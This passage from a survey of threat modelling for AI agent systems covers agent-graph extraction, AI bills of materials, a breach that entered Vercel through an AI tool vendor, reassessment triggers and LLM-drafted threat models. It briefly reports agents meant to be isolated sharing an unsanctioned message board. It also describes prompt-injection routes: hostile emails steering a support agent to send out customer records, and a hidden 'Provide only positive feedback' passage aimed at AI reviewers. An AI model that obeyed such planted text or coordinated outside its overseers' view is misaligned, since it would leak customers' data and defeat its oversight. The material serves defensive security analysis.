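*AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that interprets 143 such constructs in five frameworks. It builds a graph whose nodes are agents, prompts, models, tools, memories and control policies, such as a rule that a person must approve an action. The edges show which parts belong together, which parts can activate others, and where data can go.

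In the researchers' example, one agent can search the web and another can send email. No function in the code passes search results to the email tool. But the first agent can hand its work to the second, and they share a memory, so text from a website could influence an email. The graph contains this route and shows that the email tool requires approval.

The program reports a combination of a prompt, an agent and a sensitive tool as a risky route if data from the prompt can reach the agent, the agent can activate the tool, and the agent's data can enter the tool's input. Since nobody can predict what a model will decide, the program includes everything the code permits. Its reports are therefore hypotheses, like the computed paths in the previous section. It found 4,357 such combinations in 238 of 5,399 open-source projects. The most common consequence was that the agent could send something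 to an outside party.

On a sample of 60 projects, AgentFlow recorded a median of 17 nodes and 28 edges per project, compared with four nodes and no edges for Agent-Wiz and 2.5 nodes and two edges for Agentic Radar, both earlier programs. Agentic Radar also failed on 29 projects. These counts don't measure how much of what each program recorded was correct.

A scan of A's code would list the tools for K, C and T. It wouldn't show that customers can edit articles in K or that T displays images, because those facts are in other teams' code. Wang and colleagues also leave out finished products, such as coding assistants, and agents that people build without writing code, so a company has to find these in other records.

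*Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026) adds more of the security context that a reviewer needs. Its program, AgentSecGraph, labels each sensitive operation with the trust boundary involved, any privileges visible in the code and any "candidate guards". The word "candidate" is apt because finding a check in the code doesn't prove that the check works. For instance, a program could find the call to the filter in M without showing which emails get past it.

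### Inventories of models, agents and tool servers

Many companies already keep a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in a product and their versions. When someone discovers a flaw in a component, companies can use the list to find which products contain it. Several projects extend the idea to AI. *AIGen* (2026) describes a program that produces such a list from MLflow, which teams use to track the models they train. The list covers datasets, model weights, training pipelines and the software needed to run them. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) examines OWASP's generator for models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

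These inventories suit a company that trains or downloads models. The assistant team probably rents its model from a supplier and can't inspect the weights. For downloaded models, *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes recording a hash of the weights, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. For rented models, it proposes a certificate from the supplier confirming which version runs at a given address. That would help with drift, but only if suppliers agree to issue them. The survey also adds system prompts, the initial contents of memory and connected tool servers to the inventory, because they all affect what an agent does.

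An inventory should record each tool server's name and version number, its descriptions of its tools, the inputs each tool accepts and any approval steps. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) points out that the server gives these descriptions to the agent, and that they influence which tools the model calls and how. If the company stores a hash of each description and compares it every day, it will notice a changed description even when the supplier doesn't send the optional notice, but it won't notice a change in what a tool does if the description stays the same.

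*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) does something similar for skills, which are packages of instructions and code that an agent can load. Its inventory records each skill's hash, dependencies, known flaws and declared permissions, which are the permissions the developer says the skill needs. The skill's actual access depends on the account the agent uses, and the company's permission records show what that account can reach.

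A shorter inventory that records links can be more useful for threat modelling than a longer one that doesn't. Wang and colleagues ran four inventory programs on 100 projects. Trusera produced the most entries, 3,615, but none of them was an agent, and it recorded no links. AgentFlow produced 2,295 entries and 1,008 links, such as which agent uses which tool. Without the links, the assistant team could learn that the company has an agent and a customer database, but not that the agent can read the database.

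### From network traffic to a threat model

Pecka, Ben Othmane and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Automated Threat Modeling of Cloud-Based Systems Through Extracting Software Architecture from Configuration*, start from the running system instead. Their method combines configuration with observed traffic in five steps:

1. The program collects the system's components, the network zones they belong to, the interfaces where they accept connections, and the access policies that govern who may connect to whom.
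2. It collects observed flows. Each has a source, a destination, a port or protocol, and a verdict, which is the network's decision to allow or block it.
3. It creates a node for each component and tries to match both ends of every flow to a node, using network addresses and service names. If it identifies both ends and they are different components, it draws an edge between them.
4. It checks each edge against the policies and interfaces, and flags the edge as anomalous if no policy permits it or no listed interface accepts it.
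5. It turns each zone into a trust boundary, each node into a process, data store or external entity, and each edge into a data flow. Flows that cross a boundary get a mark for closer scrutiny.

A second procedure applies STRIDE to the result and searches for attack paths that cross several boundaries.

Suppose the company applies the five steps to the support assistant. M, K and A share one network zone, and C and T each have their own. The list of components also includes the test program that has the password for A's account.

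| Observed connection | Match | Result |
|---|---|---|
| M to A | Both ends known and permitted | Data flow inside one zone |
| A to T | Both ends known and permitted | Data flow marked for scrutiny |
| Test program to C | Both ends known, but no policy permits it | Anomalous data flow |
| An employee's browser to an outside image server | Neither end is on the list | Discarded |

Finding the anomalous flow is a success, because the assistant team's own diagram doesn't include the test program. Two of the other rows show problems. The connection from M to A carries strangers' text and is the most dangerous in the system, but it is unmarked because both services are in the same zone. A zone groups machines that a network administrator treats alike, which may have little to do with who wrote the data passing between them.

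The discarded connection would reveal customer data leaving through an image in a ticket. A safer rule would keep every unmatched address as an unknown node until someone identified it. Pecka and colleagues may do something like this in practice, since their example of an unprotected server relies on seeing traffic from outside. However, the published algorithm drops any flow with an unmatched address at either end.

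The direction of data flow is a problem here too. A starts each lookup in C, so a log would normally show a flow from A to C, although the retrieved data moves from C to A. The company would need to reverse such arrows before computing data paths.

### A test with 17 planted threats

To test the method, Pecka and colleagues set up a system for building and releasing software. Its eight components included a code store, a build server, a database, a store of training data and a service that ran a fraud detection model. They deployed it on Kubernetes (software that runs applications across many machines), on Amazon's cloud (AWS), and on three virtual machines, which they call "bare metal". On each platform, they planted the same 17 types of threat. Ten concerned ordinary infrastructure, such as a build server open to the internet, and seven concerned machine learning, such as a build server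 that could overwrite training data.

The method detected all 17 on every platform. The researchers compared it with six widely used security scanners.

| Tool | Infrastructure threats found, of 10 | Machine learning threats found, of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Pecka and colleagues' method | 10 | 7 |
| Kubescape | 8 | 0 |
| Prowler | 8 | 0 |
| Docker Bench Security | 7 | 0 |
| Checkov | 3 | 0 |
| Trivy | 1 | 0 |
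| KubeLinter | 1 | 0 |

The perfect score is less impressive than it looks because the researchers both chose the threats and wrote the rules for detecting them. The result usefully shows that one set of rules can recognise the same faults on three quite different platforms, but it doesn't show how many faults the method would miss in a system somebody else had built.

The researchers also didn't count false alarms, which matters because a program that flagged every component would have found all 17 too. The program reported 49 threats on bare metal and 47 on Kubernetes, including repeated instances of the same type. The researchers don't state how many of these reports were correct, and they didn't run the program on a copy of the system without the planted faults.

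The comparison favours the new method in several ways. The six scanners ran on their default settings, but the researchers judged that five of them could find four of the machine learning threats with suitable rules written for them. The new method also runs some of these scanners within its own scan: Trivy and Kubescape on Kubernetes, Docker Bench and Checkov on bare metal, and Prowler and Checkov on AWS. Some of its ten infrastructure detections may therefore have come from them. Together, the six scanners found nine of the ten.

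It is also unclear how much the traffic contributed. Pecka and colleagues argue that five of the threats can't be confirmed without observing traffic, including unencrypted communication and the build server's access to production. But in their results, each of those two threats was found by three of the rival scanners. They don't report a run with configuration alone, which would have settled the question. The step that flags unpermitted flows also had little to flag, because one of the planted faults was a network that let every component connect to every other.

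The system used a conventional fraud detection model and contained no language model or agent. Most of the machine learning threats were familiar mistakes, such as missing logins and unencrypted transfers, on components that happened to store or run a model. Recognising those components is still useful, because a general scanner wouldn't normally treat a folder of training data as important.

A scan took between half a minute and just over three minutes.

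| Platform | Total time | What took most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes | 33 seconds | Running Trivy and Kubescape (31 seconds) |
| Bare metal | 192 seconds | Recording traffic (180 seconds) |
| AWS | 60 seconds | Waiting for Amazon to deliver the traffic logs (58 seconds) |

Matching the flows and drawing the graph took a fraction of a second, but the system had only eight components. In the worst case, the matching time grows with the square of the system's size. The researchers expect real systems to do better because most services talk to only a few others, but they leave a large-scale test for later.

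The three-minute recording is a more serious limit. The researchers ran complete workflows before the analysis so that every connection would appear. A real company can't do this for a nightly backup or a report that runs once a year, so it would have to record continuously. On Kubernetes, the recording software used 1.9 gigabytes of memory, about 7% of what the small test cluster had.

### What traffic leaves out

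The method uses addresses and ports and ignores the contents of messages, so it works even when traffic is encrypted. But a harmless email and one that tells A to approve a refund produce the same record, a message from M to A. For example, the posted version of Pecka and colleagues' own paper has a passage after the references that begins "Provide only positive feedback" and asks for a recommendation to publish. It looks like a prompt injection aimed at reviewers who use language models. A network log of a reviewer uploading the paper would be the same without the passage.

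A view of the running system also doesn't show what each part is for. Iqbal, in an article for the network company Cisco, describes two sets of storage folders in the same cloud account, one for customers and one for administrators. They look alike in such a view but need different access rules. Someone has to label them before a program can tell whether a connection to one of them is a problem, so the view needs more work before it becomes a threat model.

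Even permitted connections can carry messages that nobody planned for. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published by the AI evaluation organisation METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had shared an unsanctioned message board.

Agent logs fill part of this gap because they contain the text itself. If A logs each email with the lookups and tickets that followed, a reviewer can see that a stranger's message changed what A did. The log would also contain customers' details, so it would be another data store to protect and would need its own node in the graph.

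### From Context AI to Vercel

Traffic records also leave out connections between two outside services. One such connection led to a breach in 2026 at Vercel, a company that hosts websites and applications. According to Vercel's bulletin (2026), the attack began at Context AI, which made an AI tool that a Vercel employee used. The attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account, then the employee's Vercel account, and then read customers' environment variables, but only those that customers had not marked as sensitive. Environment variables are settings that a hosted program reads when it runs, and they often include passwords and keys.

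Context AI's *Security Update* (2026) explains how the company was connected to Vercel. Context AI's AI Office Suite let agents act in a user's other applications. To do this, it held OAuth tokens, which let one service use a person's account at another without knowing the password. At least one Vercel employee had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, which Vercel's Google settings appear to have permitted. An intruder in Context AI's cloud systems probably stole the tokens and seems to have used one to enter Vercel's Google Workspace.

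Each step corresponds to an edge that a system graph could have contained.

| Step | Edge | Where a record could exist |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker to Context AI | Access to its cloud systems | Context AI's own logs |
| Context AI to the employee's Google account | May act as | Google Workspace's list of authorised apps |
| Google account to Vercel account | May act as | Vercel's account and sign-in records |
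| Vercel account to environment variables | Permission to read | Vercel's permission records and access logs |

Context AI would not have appeared in Vercel's source code or deployment files. It would not have been on Vercel's list of suppliers either, because Vercel as a company was not a customer. When Context AI's software used the employee's account, the traffic ran between Context AI and Google and did not need to pass through Vercel's network. A check for unpermitted flows would not have flagged the access, because the employee had approved it and the settings allowed it.

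The remaining source is the permission records. Google Workspace administrators can look up which outside apps have access to their users' accounts, and Vercel published the app's identifier so that other companies could check for it. A program that regularly imported this list would have added Context AI to the graph as a component allowed to act as the employee. That edge alone might not have worried anyone, because large companies have many such grants and most lead to nothing more sensitive than a calendar. It becomes alarming when the graph also shows that this employee's account leads to customers' secrets.

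The timing shows why a company can't leave this to its suppliers. Context AI discovered the intrusion in March, hired investigators, and notified one customer it had identified as affected. It learned about the stolen tokens in April, partly from Vercel. Until then, Vercel could have found the connection only in its own records.

### Merging the sources

Since each source misses something different, a company should combine them and store the origin and date of every edge. Disagreements between the sources are also worth examining. *CATMA* (2024) describes a program that compares the architecture extracted from an application's code with the one observed after deployment, and treats the differences as findings.

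An edge that appears in the code but not in the traffic may belong to a feature that nobody uses or to a job that runs once a year. It should stay in the graph, because an attacker could still use it. If an edge appears in the traffic but not in the code, someone may have deployed a different version, run a script by hand or broken in. The company can often withdraw a permission that appears in neither, which removes attack paths with little effort. The owner should confirm the change first, because an incomplete traffic record can miss a yearly job that would fail without the permission.

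Automatic collection can also supply evidence for some recorded assumptions. The support assistant's team relies on A being able to read C but not change it, and a program can check this every night against the permissions of A's account. It can also compare the accounts that may edit K with the employee directory. None of the five sources is enough to confirm the assumption that the filter in M catches hostile emails. Permission records don't cover it, traffic looks the same whether or not the filter works, and A's log shows only attacks already tried, so the mail team still has to test the filter with new attacks.

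## Deciding what to reassess after a change

A program that rebuilds the system graph every night will find a change almost every time. Most changes won't matter, and no company can redo every assessment whenever a team adds a service. Because the graph stores which conclusions rely on which parts of the system, people can reopen only the few that rely on the parts that changed.

### The update cycle

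A trigger is an event that obliges someone to review part of a threat model. The review that follows has six steps:

1. Detect the change. A program compares the new graph with the last one, or a person reports something the graph can't show, such as a newly published attack.
2. Find the affected nodes.
3. Recompute the attack paths that could run through them, and compare the results with the old ones.
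4. Reopen every assessment that relied on a path being absent, a control working or an assumption being true.
5. Assign each reopened assessment to an owner, with a deadline.
6. Record the decision and the reason for it, even if the decision is to do nothing. Otherwise the next reviewer can't tell whether a colleague accepted the change or never looked at it.

The second step depends on whether the team has removed something or added something. If a team removes or weakens a control, the program follows the "relies on" edges back from that control to the assessments that need it. If a team adds a data flow, the same search returns nothing because no assessment relies on the flow yet, so the program has to work out which nodes the flow newly connects. For a new flow from X to Y, any newly connected pair must start at X or a node that could already reach X, and end at Y or a node that Y could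 already reach. The program therefore only needs to search backwards from X and forwards from Y, however large the rest of the graph is.

### A new tool that sends email

Suppose a platform team runs a shared catalogue of tools for all the company's agents, and an assistant may call any tool in it. If the platform team adds a tool that sends email to an outside recipient, the assistant can send that email the same day, even though the assistant team hasn't changed its code.

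The graph now has eight nodes and two more flows, from A to E and from E to R. Before the change, data could get from the first node to the second in 10 of the 56 (8 × 7) ordered pairs of nodes, and now it can in 21. The 11 newly connected pairs are O, M, K, C and A to E, the same five nodes to R, and E to R. T gains no connection because no flow leaves it.

Nobody needs to hold 11 reviews.

| Newly connected pair | What it could mean | Does it need a decision? |
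|---|---|---|
| C to R | Customer records leave the company | Yes, urgently |
| O to R | A stranger gets the company to email text of the stranger's choice to someone else | Yes |
| A to R | A's own instructions leave the company | Yes, if they contain anything confidential |
| K to R | Help articles leave the company | Only if some articles are internal |
| M to R | The text of a customer's email reaches someone else | Probably not, because A handles one email at a time |
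| Five pairs ending at E, and E to R | Steps on the routes above | Not separately |

The first row overturns the assistant team's earlier conclusion that A couldn't leak data to strangers because it had no tool for sending anything outside the company. Now O can write an email that steers A into looking up a customer in C and sending the record through E to R, which may be the attacker's second address.

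Letting E reply only to the email's sender isn't enough, because the attacker sent the email and would receive the reply. The team would also have to restrict A to looking up the sender's own record. Suppose the team instead decides to keep E but have an employee approve every outgoing message, and records that decision with the platform team's agreement.

### Tickets that customers can read

A month later, the support team gives customers accounts on T so they can follow their own cases. A's code, tools, permissions and model have not changed. But the assistant team had accepted the risk of customer details appearing in tickets because it assumed that only staff read tickets, and that assumption is now false.

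The support team can discover this before the launch by searching the graph for everything that relies on the staff login. The assistant team then reopens its assessment about customer details in tickets, and the support team reopens its own about strangers reading internal notes.

A program that listed only newly connected pairs would miss a new route here. If R stands for anyone outside the company who receives its data, the new flow runs from T to R. The other six nodes could already reach R through E, so the only new pair is T to R. The program would not list C to R, which has been connected for a month, even though C now has a second route to R through tickets. The employee who approves emails will not see data sent that way. For the few pairs that matter most, the program should check whether any route remains after it removes those the company has already dealt with.

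Limiting each customer to their own tickets would not close the route either. An attacker could write in as a customer, get A to copy another customer's record into the resulting ticket, and then log in to read it. The support team could hide the fields that A writes until an employee has checked them. This would protect the customer records but slow down answers.

### Incremental analysis in cars

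Car engineers faced the problem of repeated reassessment earlier, because a car needs security updates for years after its makers have assessed it. *Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering* (2018) sets out the principle that an incremental change to a system should require only incremental changes to its assessments. In its example, engineers add checks that a crash signal is plausible, to stop attackers from triggering an airbag. The safety engineer then has to assess whether those checks could stop the airbag from opening in a real crash, but doesn't have to reassess the other safety concerns. A security fix is therefore a change that itself needs review, as the approval step on E would be.

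*Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (Dantas, Nigam and Ruess, 2020) works through a fuller example for a then-new car security standard. One reason it gives for avoiding complete reassessments is that in aviation, where regulators certify software, changing a single line of code can cost on the order of millions of dollars.

One example is a car headlamp that an onboard computer switches on and off through messages on an internal network. Engineers give a program the architecture, the possible kinds of damage, their severity, and the points outsiders can reach: Bluetooth, the mobile phone connection and a diagnostic socket. The program finds three paths from these points to the headlamp's network and recommends a firewall.

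The researchers then added one feature, software updates for the computer that controls the headlamp. The program found three paths by which an attacker could install malicious code, one from each entry point. It proposed a monitor, either on the network or attached to the computer, that would let only authorised users write to the computer. Attaching it to the computer looked better for performance, because it would inspect only messages addressed to that computer instead of every message on the network.

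This is close to what the support assistant needs after gaining E, but a person had to supply the potential threat of malicious code. The program then checked whether an attacker could carry it out. Dantas and colleagues had also not yet implemented efficient updating of conclusions, though they wrote that existing algorithms for logic programs could probably be adapted for it. They report that their approach greatly increases efficiency, but their worked example includes no timings, comparison with a complete reassessment or count of missed threats.

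### Code review, operations and the calendar

*Continuous TRAIL*, which the security consultancy Trail of Bits wrote for clients whose systems it has already assessed, makes code review the trigger for reassessment. Before a team merges a significant change, someone has to investigate and document how it affects the security of the architecture. The reviewer first checks whether the change adds a component, a trust zone (a group of components where access to one gives access to the others), a threat actor such as a new user role, or a connection between zones. If it does, the reviewer then checks whether it contradicts an earlier assumption, and whether it lets anyone gain privileges, reach new data or make outside connections that they couldn't make before.

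These are good questions to ask about E, and the last one describes the new leak exactly. But the platform team would answer them, because its code changed, and that team may not know that strangers can steer A. The guide also tells teams still building a system to record connections between zones, not between individual components. This saves a lot of work, but if E had already been in use elsewhere and was in the same zone as A, the guide would not have required anyone to record the new flow from A to E.

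The Cloud Security Alliance's *It's Time to Make Cloud Threat Modeling Continuous* (2025) takes most of its triggers for reassessment from operations. It lists 11, each with the information to gather, the results to produce and the teams responsible. After an identity change, for instance, the teams should compare the old and new roles and policies and analyze the added privileges. Other triggers are a new model or tool for an AI system, a new public interface, a changed default at a cloud provider, and an incident. Both changes to the support assistant would trigger a reassessment, E because it is a new tool and the customer accounts on T because they change who has access. So would settings that an administrator changes by hand, which never go through code review.

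The Cloud Security Alliance says its 11 triggers turn threat modelling from a calendar activity into one driven by signals, but one of them is a periodic refresh, quarterly for the most important systems. Including a periodic refresh is sensible because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a change, though it may happen long after the change. If the assistant team reviewed its threat model every January and the platform team added E in February, customer records would be exposed for 11 months.

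Neither source has much on attackers learning something new. Kohnfelder and Shostack (2025), in *Publish Your Threat Models!*, would update a threat model when a prominent attack on another product demonstrates a new tactic, or when automation makes a known tactic common, as well as for new features, incidents and annual reviews. They would also update it after changes in the environment, such as Microsoft's Recall feature starting to record messages that an app otherwise stores only in encrypted form.

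| Trigger | Email tool E | Tickets opened to customers | New attack method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code review | Visible to the platform team, not the assistant team | Visible to the support team if it makes the change in code | Not visible |
| Operations | Visible as a new tool for A | Visible as new outside accounts on T | Visible only after an incident or a test |
| Calendar | Visible, perhaps months late | Visible, perhaps months late | Visible if the reviewer looks for it |
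| Security news | Not visible | Not visible | Visible, often within days |

A threat model stored as code is a way of making some of these triggers work rather than a trigger itself. In the simplest version, which Trail of Bits suggests, the team keeps its model as text files in the same repository as the program, so that one review covers both. Trail of Bits also mentions tools such as Threagile, which reads a structured description of the architecture and applies rules to it. A structured file can hold an assumption together with the test that would refute it:

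```
assumption: No account outside the employee directory
            can open a ticket or receive its text
owner:      support team
needed by:  assistant team, threat 1
check:      compare accounts on T with the directory
run:        nightly, and before any change to login on T
if false:   reopen threat 1
```

Where the check runs matters more than where the file is stored. If the file is in the assistant team's repository and the check runs only when that team changes its code, customers could be reading tickets for months before the check fails. The check has to run against T's settings, and ideally the support team sees the failure before it releases the change.

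### Changes that leave the diagram untouched

Some of the most important changes to an agent add no node and no arrow.

| Change | What it could do to the support assistant | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | A obeys an email that the old version ignored | Log the version the supplier reports, and repeat saved attacks on a schedule in case the supplier reports nothing |
| Edited prompt | A loses an instruction never to mark refunds as approved | Keep the prompt under code review, and compare the running copy with the approved one |
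| Edited tool description | A calls a tool more often or passes it different data | Compare a hash of the description every day |
| Wider permissions | A can change records in C as well as read them | Compare the account's permissions with the last approved list every night |
| New content in K | An article contains instructions that A follows | Log who edits each article, and test A with new articles before publishing them |

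Whether the graph reveals such a change depends partly on how much it stores. If A's node includes its model version, a hash of its prompt and the permissions of its account, the nightly comparison will find three of the five. New articles are harder to detect because K is supposed to change. A hash of its contents would differ every day and people would soon ignore it, so it is better to monitor who can edit K and leave routine edits by employees to testing.

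Detecting a change is also easier than judging its effect. A program can recompute the attack paths to find what A could do with wider permissions, but it can't tell from a version number whether a new model is easier to manipulate. To find out, the assistant team has to send its hostile emails through the test system again. Even if none of 100 varied emails succeeds, the true success rate could still be close to 3%, by the usual 95% confidence limit, and at that rate an attacker making thousands of attempts would get through.

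New information alone can also change an assessment. *ACTISM* (2024), a method for keeping car security models current, includes an example in which someone discloses a vulnerability but the car stays the same. The researchers revised the attack's feasibility rating. They also raised its safety impact from "none" to "low", because an attacker could now manipulate some vehicle functions and cause light or moderate injuries. The overall risk rose from medium to high. A reviewer who reassessed only the likelihood of an attack would have missed the change in safety impact. The example re-rates one threat and doesn't test whether the method would identify the right threat to reassess in a large model.

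### An assumption that failed because attackers improved

RSA, a widely used method for encrypting and signing data, shows how an assumption can weaken without any change to the systems that rely on it. An RSA public key contains the product of two large primes. Anyone who finds the primes can work out the private key, then read messages meant for its owner or sign messages in the owner's name. RSA is safe only while factoring the product takes more computing power than an attacker can obtain.

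In February 2020, researchers factored the 829-bit challenge number RSA-250. According to Schneier on Security's *RSA-250 Factored* (2020), this took about 2,700 core-years on tens of thousands of machines over a few months. The public record stood until 3 September 2026, when Eric Lu factored the 862-bit RSA-260 (Gudipati, *50286...78379 (130-digits)*, 2026). Sixteen days later, Weis factored an 896-bit number with Anthropic's model Claude (*RSA-896*, 2026).

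*Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that factoring RSA-896 took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, or roughly 1,100 GPUs running at once. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) adds that these GPUs were otherwise idle. Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on them. Earlier estimates of what an attacker could do had therefore depended partly on how much engineering effort anyone would put into the problem, and AI made that work much easier.

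Many older systems still use 1024-bit keys. The software for RSA-250 used a method called the number field sieve, and the standard estimate of the work it needs to factor a number N is

exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)).

Going from 896 to 1024 bits multiplies the work by about 30, which would turn 30 GPU-years into roughly 900. A company with 10,000 GPUs could do that in about a month. The formula is a rough guide, since it ignores memory and the difficulty of spreading one stage of the calculation across many machines. It also estimates that 2048-bit keys take about a billion times more work than 1024-bit keys, so the RSA-896 result is weak evidence about the security of 2048-bit keys unless someone finds a better method.

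Other results have weakened 1024-bit keys further. Schneier on Security's *Entries Tagged "RSA"* (2026) describes an attack that forged 1024-bit signatures with 1,380 core-years of computing. The attack doesn't reveal the private key, and it works only on signatures without padding, the extra formatting that real systems normally use. In November, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that AI agents working with cryptographers had cut the cost of forging such signatures and found a cheaper way to factor the keys.

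Suppose M checks the signatures on emails from a delivery company, which still signs with a 1024-bit key, and A opens a refund ticket whenever that company reports a lost parcel. The mail team has written down the assumption that nobody else can sign as the delivery company. At an annual review in August 2026, the team would have found that the factoring record was more than six years old and nearly 200 bits short of the key's length, and would probably have renewed the assumption. By late September the team needed to reassess it, but no scan of M, A or the delivery company would have shown why.

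The mail team would have done better to record in advance what would make it reopen the assumption, for example "reopen this if anyone factors a number longer than 850 bits". The factoring of RSA-260 would have met that condition on 3 September. The limit has to be well below the length of the key, because the team needs time to persuade another company to replace the key. Prompt injection has no comparable public record, but the mail team could set a similar limit for its filter and reopen that assumption when more than 5% of newly published attacks get through.

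Teams need even earlier warning about encryption than about signatures. In Eisele's example, a company sends a partner designs that must stay secret for ten years. An attacker can save the encrypted file today and open it years later after obtaining the private key. Replacing the key protects only later files, so an assumption about encryption has to hold for as long as the data is sensitive.

### Too many alerts or too many missed changes

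An alarming headline does not always justify a reassessment. At the end of November, Paganini (2026) reported in *BSI Reviews Unproven RSA-2048 Cracking Claim* that Germany's cybersecurity agency was looking into a claim that someone had broken 2048-bit RSA, though there was no public evidence for it. Reopening every assessment that relied on such keys would have meant reviewing most of a company's systems, while ignoring the claim would have lost time if it had turned out to be true. A company with a graph can do less work by listing the assessments that would fail if the claim were true, telling their owners, and waiting for confirmation before asking them to do anything.

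Companies also have to decide every day which internal changes to reassess. A hypothetical company might make 400 changes a week, four of which break an assumption that another team relies on. Spending 15 minutes on each change would take 100 hours a week, and 99% of the reviews would find nothing. If the company reviewed only changes that opened a route from customer data to an outsider, or from an outsider to a payment, there might be 20 reviews a week. These would take five hours and perhaps catch three of the four broken assumptions. Whether this is the better approach depends on how much harm the missed change could cause.

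Teams are usually under pressure to reduce the number of alerts. *Continuous Risk Assessment in Secure DevOps* (Czekster, 2024) cites earlier research on how hard it is to keep up the pace of software delivery while maintaining threat models. Teams can drop some alerts without losing anything. The 11 new pairs created by E have one cause, so they need one review. When a supplier replaces a model that 30 agents use, one group can run the shared tests before the 30 owners look at their own cases. A program can also close an alert if a check confirms that the assumption still holds, for example after a harmless change to T's login page.

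Reviewing even fewer changes means accepting that some dangerous ones will go unnoticed, so a company should choose where to take that risk. It could review every change to services on a route to customer records or payments, and leave changes to an internal lunch menu until the annual review. This works only if the graph correctly shows which services are on those routes, so the company should review every change to a new or unassessed service until someone has assessed it.

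Neither Trail of Bits nor the Cloud Security Alliance reports how many alerts its triggers produce or how many important changes they miss. A company can count its own alerts, but a missed change goes unrecorded until someone exploits it or finds it by chance. The company can estimate how many it misses by reviewing a random sample of the changes that raised no alert. In the invented company, reviewing 20 of the 380 unflagged changes each week would take another five hours and find about three missed changes a year. That is too few to calculate a precise miss rate, but each one would show the company a kind of change that its triggers don't cover.

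## Using language models to write and update threat models

Someone still has to update each reopened assessment. After the platform team adds E, for example, the assistant team has to describe the new threats, choose countermeasures and correct its old conclusions. A company with hundreds of services may have dozens of these updates waiting. A language model can draft each one in minutes from the documents a person would read.

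Most tools that do this follow five steps:

1. A program gathers design documents, diagrams and earlier threat models.
2. It retrieves the passages most relevant to the request, because the full collection may not fit into the model's input.
3. The model receives these passages with a checklist such as STRIDE, and writes a list of threats and countermeasures.
4. A program, sometimes with a second model, checks the result.
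5. A person corrects the draft and decides what to do about each threat.

The second step uses the same retrieval-augmented generation as Copilot, and it can fail without anyone noticing. If the program doesn't retrieve the support team's note that T displays images, the draft will omit the risk of a leak through images but look just as complete.

### ThreMoLIA: a proposal and a later test

*ThreMoLIA* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025) proposes a pipeline of this kind for applications that contain a language model. The pipeline would draw on requirements and design documents, architecture diagrams, earlier threat models of the same or similar applications, and monitoring data once the application is running. When someone adds a component, the pipeline would regenerate the threat model, and people would review it at their next session. A company also needs other triggers for updating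 the threat model.

The proposal includes three quality checks. The first tests whether the output follows the requested format, such as Open Threat Model. The second uses metamorphic relations, which are rules about how the output should change when the input changes. For example, renaming a component shouldn't change its threats. These rules are useful when nobody knows the right answer. The third would summarise the threat model's quality in a health score, which people could use to decide whether to refine their request.

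Jedrzejewski and colleagues concede that there are no established measures of a threat model's quality and no agreed benchmark. Hernan and colleagues said much the same in 2006. Without such a measure, a health score of 80 would be hard to interpret.

The 2025 paper describes a plan and an early trial that tested very little of it. The researchers gave ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo, already an old model, a description of a simple application and requested a threat model, without using the retrieval step. The chatbot's reply contained questions about whether to cover the whole system or one component, and which list of threats to use. The researchers found this encouraging but reported no scores.

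A year later, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, ran a proper test of ThreMoLIA with GPT-5 on two applications whose developers had deliberately made them insecure for training purposes. The known vulnerabilities served as the reference answers. An expert counted a vulnerability as covered if at least one threat described it or the condition that made it exploitable.

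ThreMoLIA covered all seven vulnerabilities in AzureGoat, a cloud application, while Microsoft's rule-based Threat Modeling Tool covered four. VulnBank, a banking application with an AI support feature, was a harder test.

| Tool and input | Vulnerabilities covered, of 63 |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's tool | 35 |
| ThreMoLIA, data flow diagram only | 46 |
| ThreMoLIA, with some project documentation | 54 |
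| ThreMoLIA, with more documentation | 52 |
| The two previous results combined | 58 |

Microsoft's tool missed all ten vulnerabilities in the AI support feature, while the best ThreMoLIA configurations covered all ten. This is better evidence than a comparison with one expert's list, because the vulnerabilities are known to exist. But Adamov and colleagues developed ThreMoLIA themselves, and they didn't count false alarms. They argue correctly that a threat with no matching vulnerability can still be valid, but without that count, a tool could raise its score by listing more threats. Both applications may also have been in GPT-5's training data. The researchers changed the applications' names to reduce this risk, but the designs might still match the training data.

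### ASTRIDE, AegisShield and Auspex

Three other tools differ from ThreMoLIA mainly in what they give the model. In *ASTRIDE*, Bandara, Hass and colleagues (2025) present a tool of the same name for modeling threats to agents. It reads pictures of diagrams. Three models that can interpret images each list threats, and a fourth combines the lists. ASTRIDE adds a category for attacks on agents, such as prompt injection, to the six in STRIDE.

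AegisShield (Grofsky, 2025) looks up recent vulnerabilities in the technologies the user has selected and recent reports of attacks on the user's industry, and adds both to the prompt. It then matches each threat to an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques.

Crossman, Plummer and colleagues (2025) wrote their threat modellers' working knowledge into the prompts of Auspex, a tool from the bank JPMorgan Chase. The tool first turns a diagram into a written description of the system, which the user can correct, and then generates threats from that description.

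| Tool and model | Test | Reference answers | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASTRIDE, three image models and gpt-oss | About 1,200 synthetic diagrams, a sixth of them for testing | Automatically generated labels | Example outputs only, with no accuracy score |
| AegisShield, GPT-4o | 15 published case studies, 30 runs each | 243 threats written by experts | Average similarity to the experts' threats of 0.51, where 1 means identical |
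| Auspex, GPT-4-Turbo | Diagrams of eight real banking systems | Judgement of the expert who had modelled each system by hand | Experts called 85 of 246 threats false positives |

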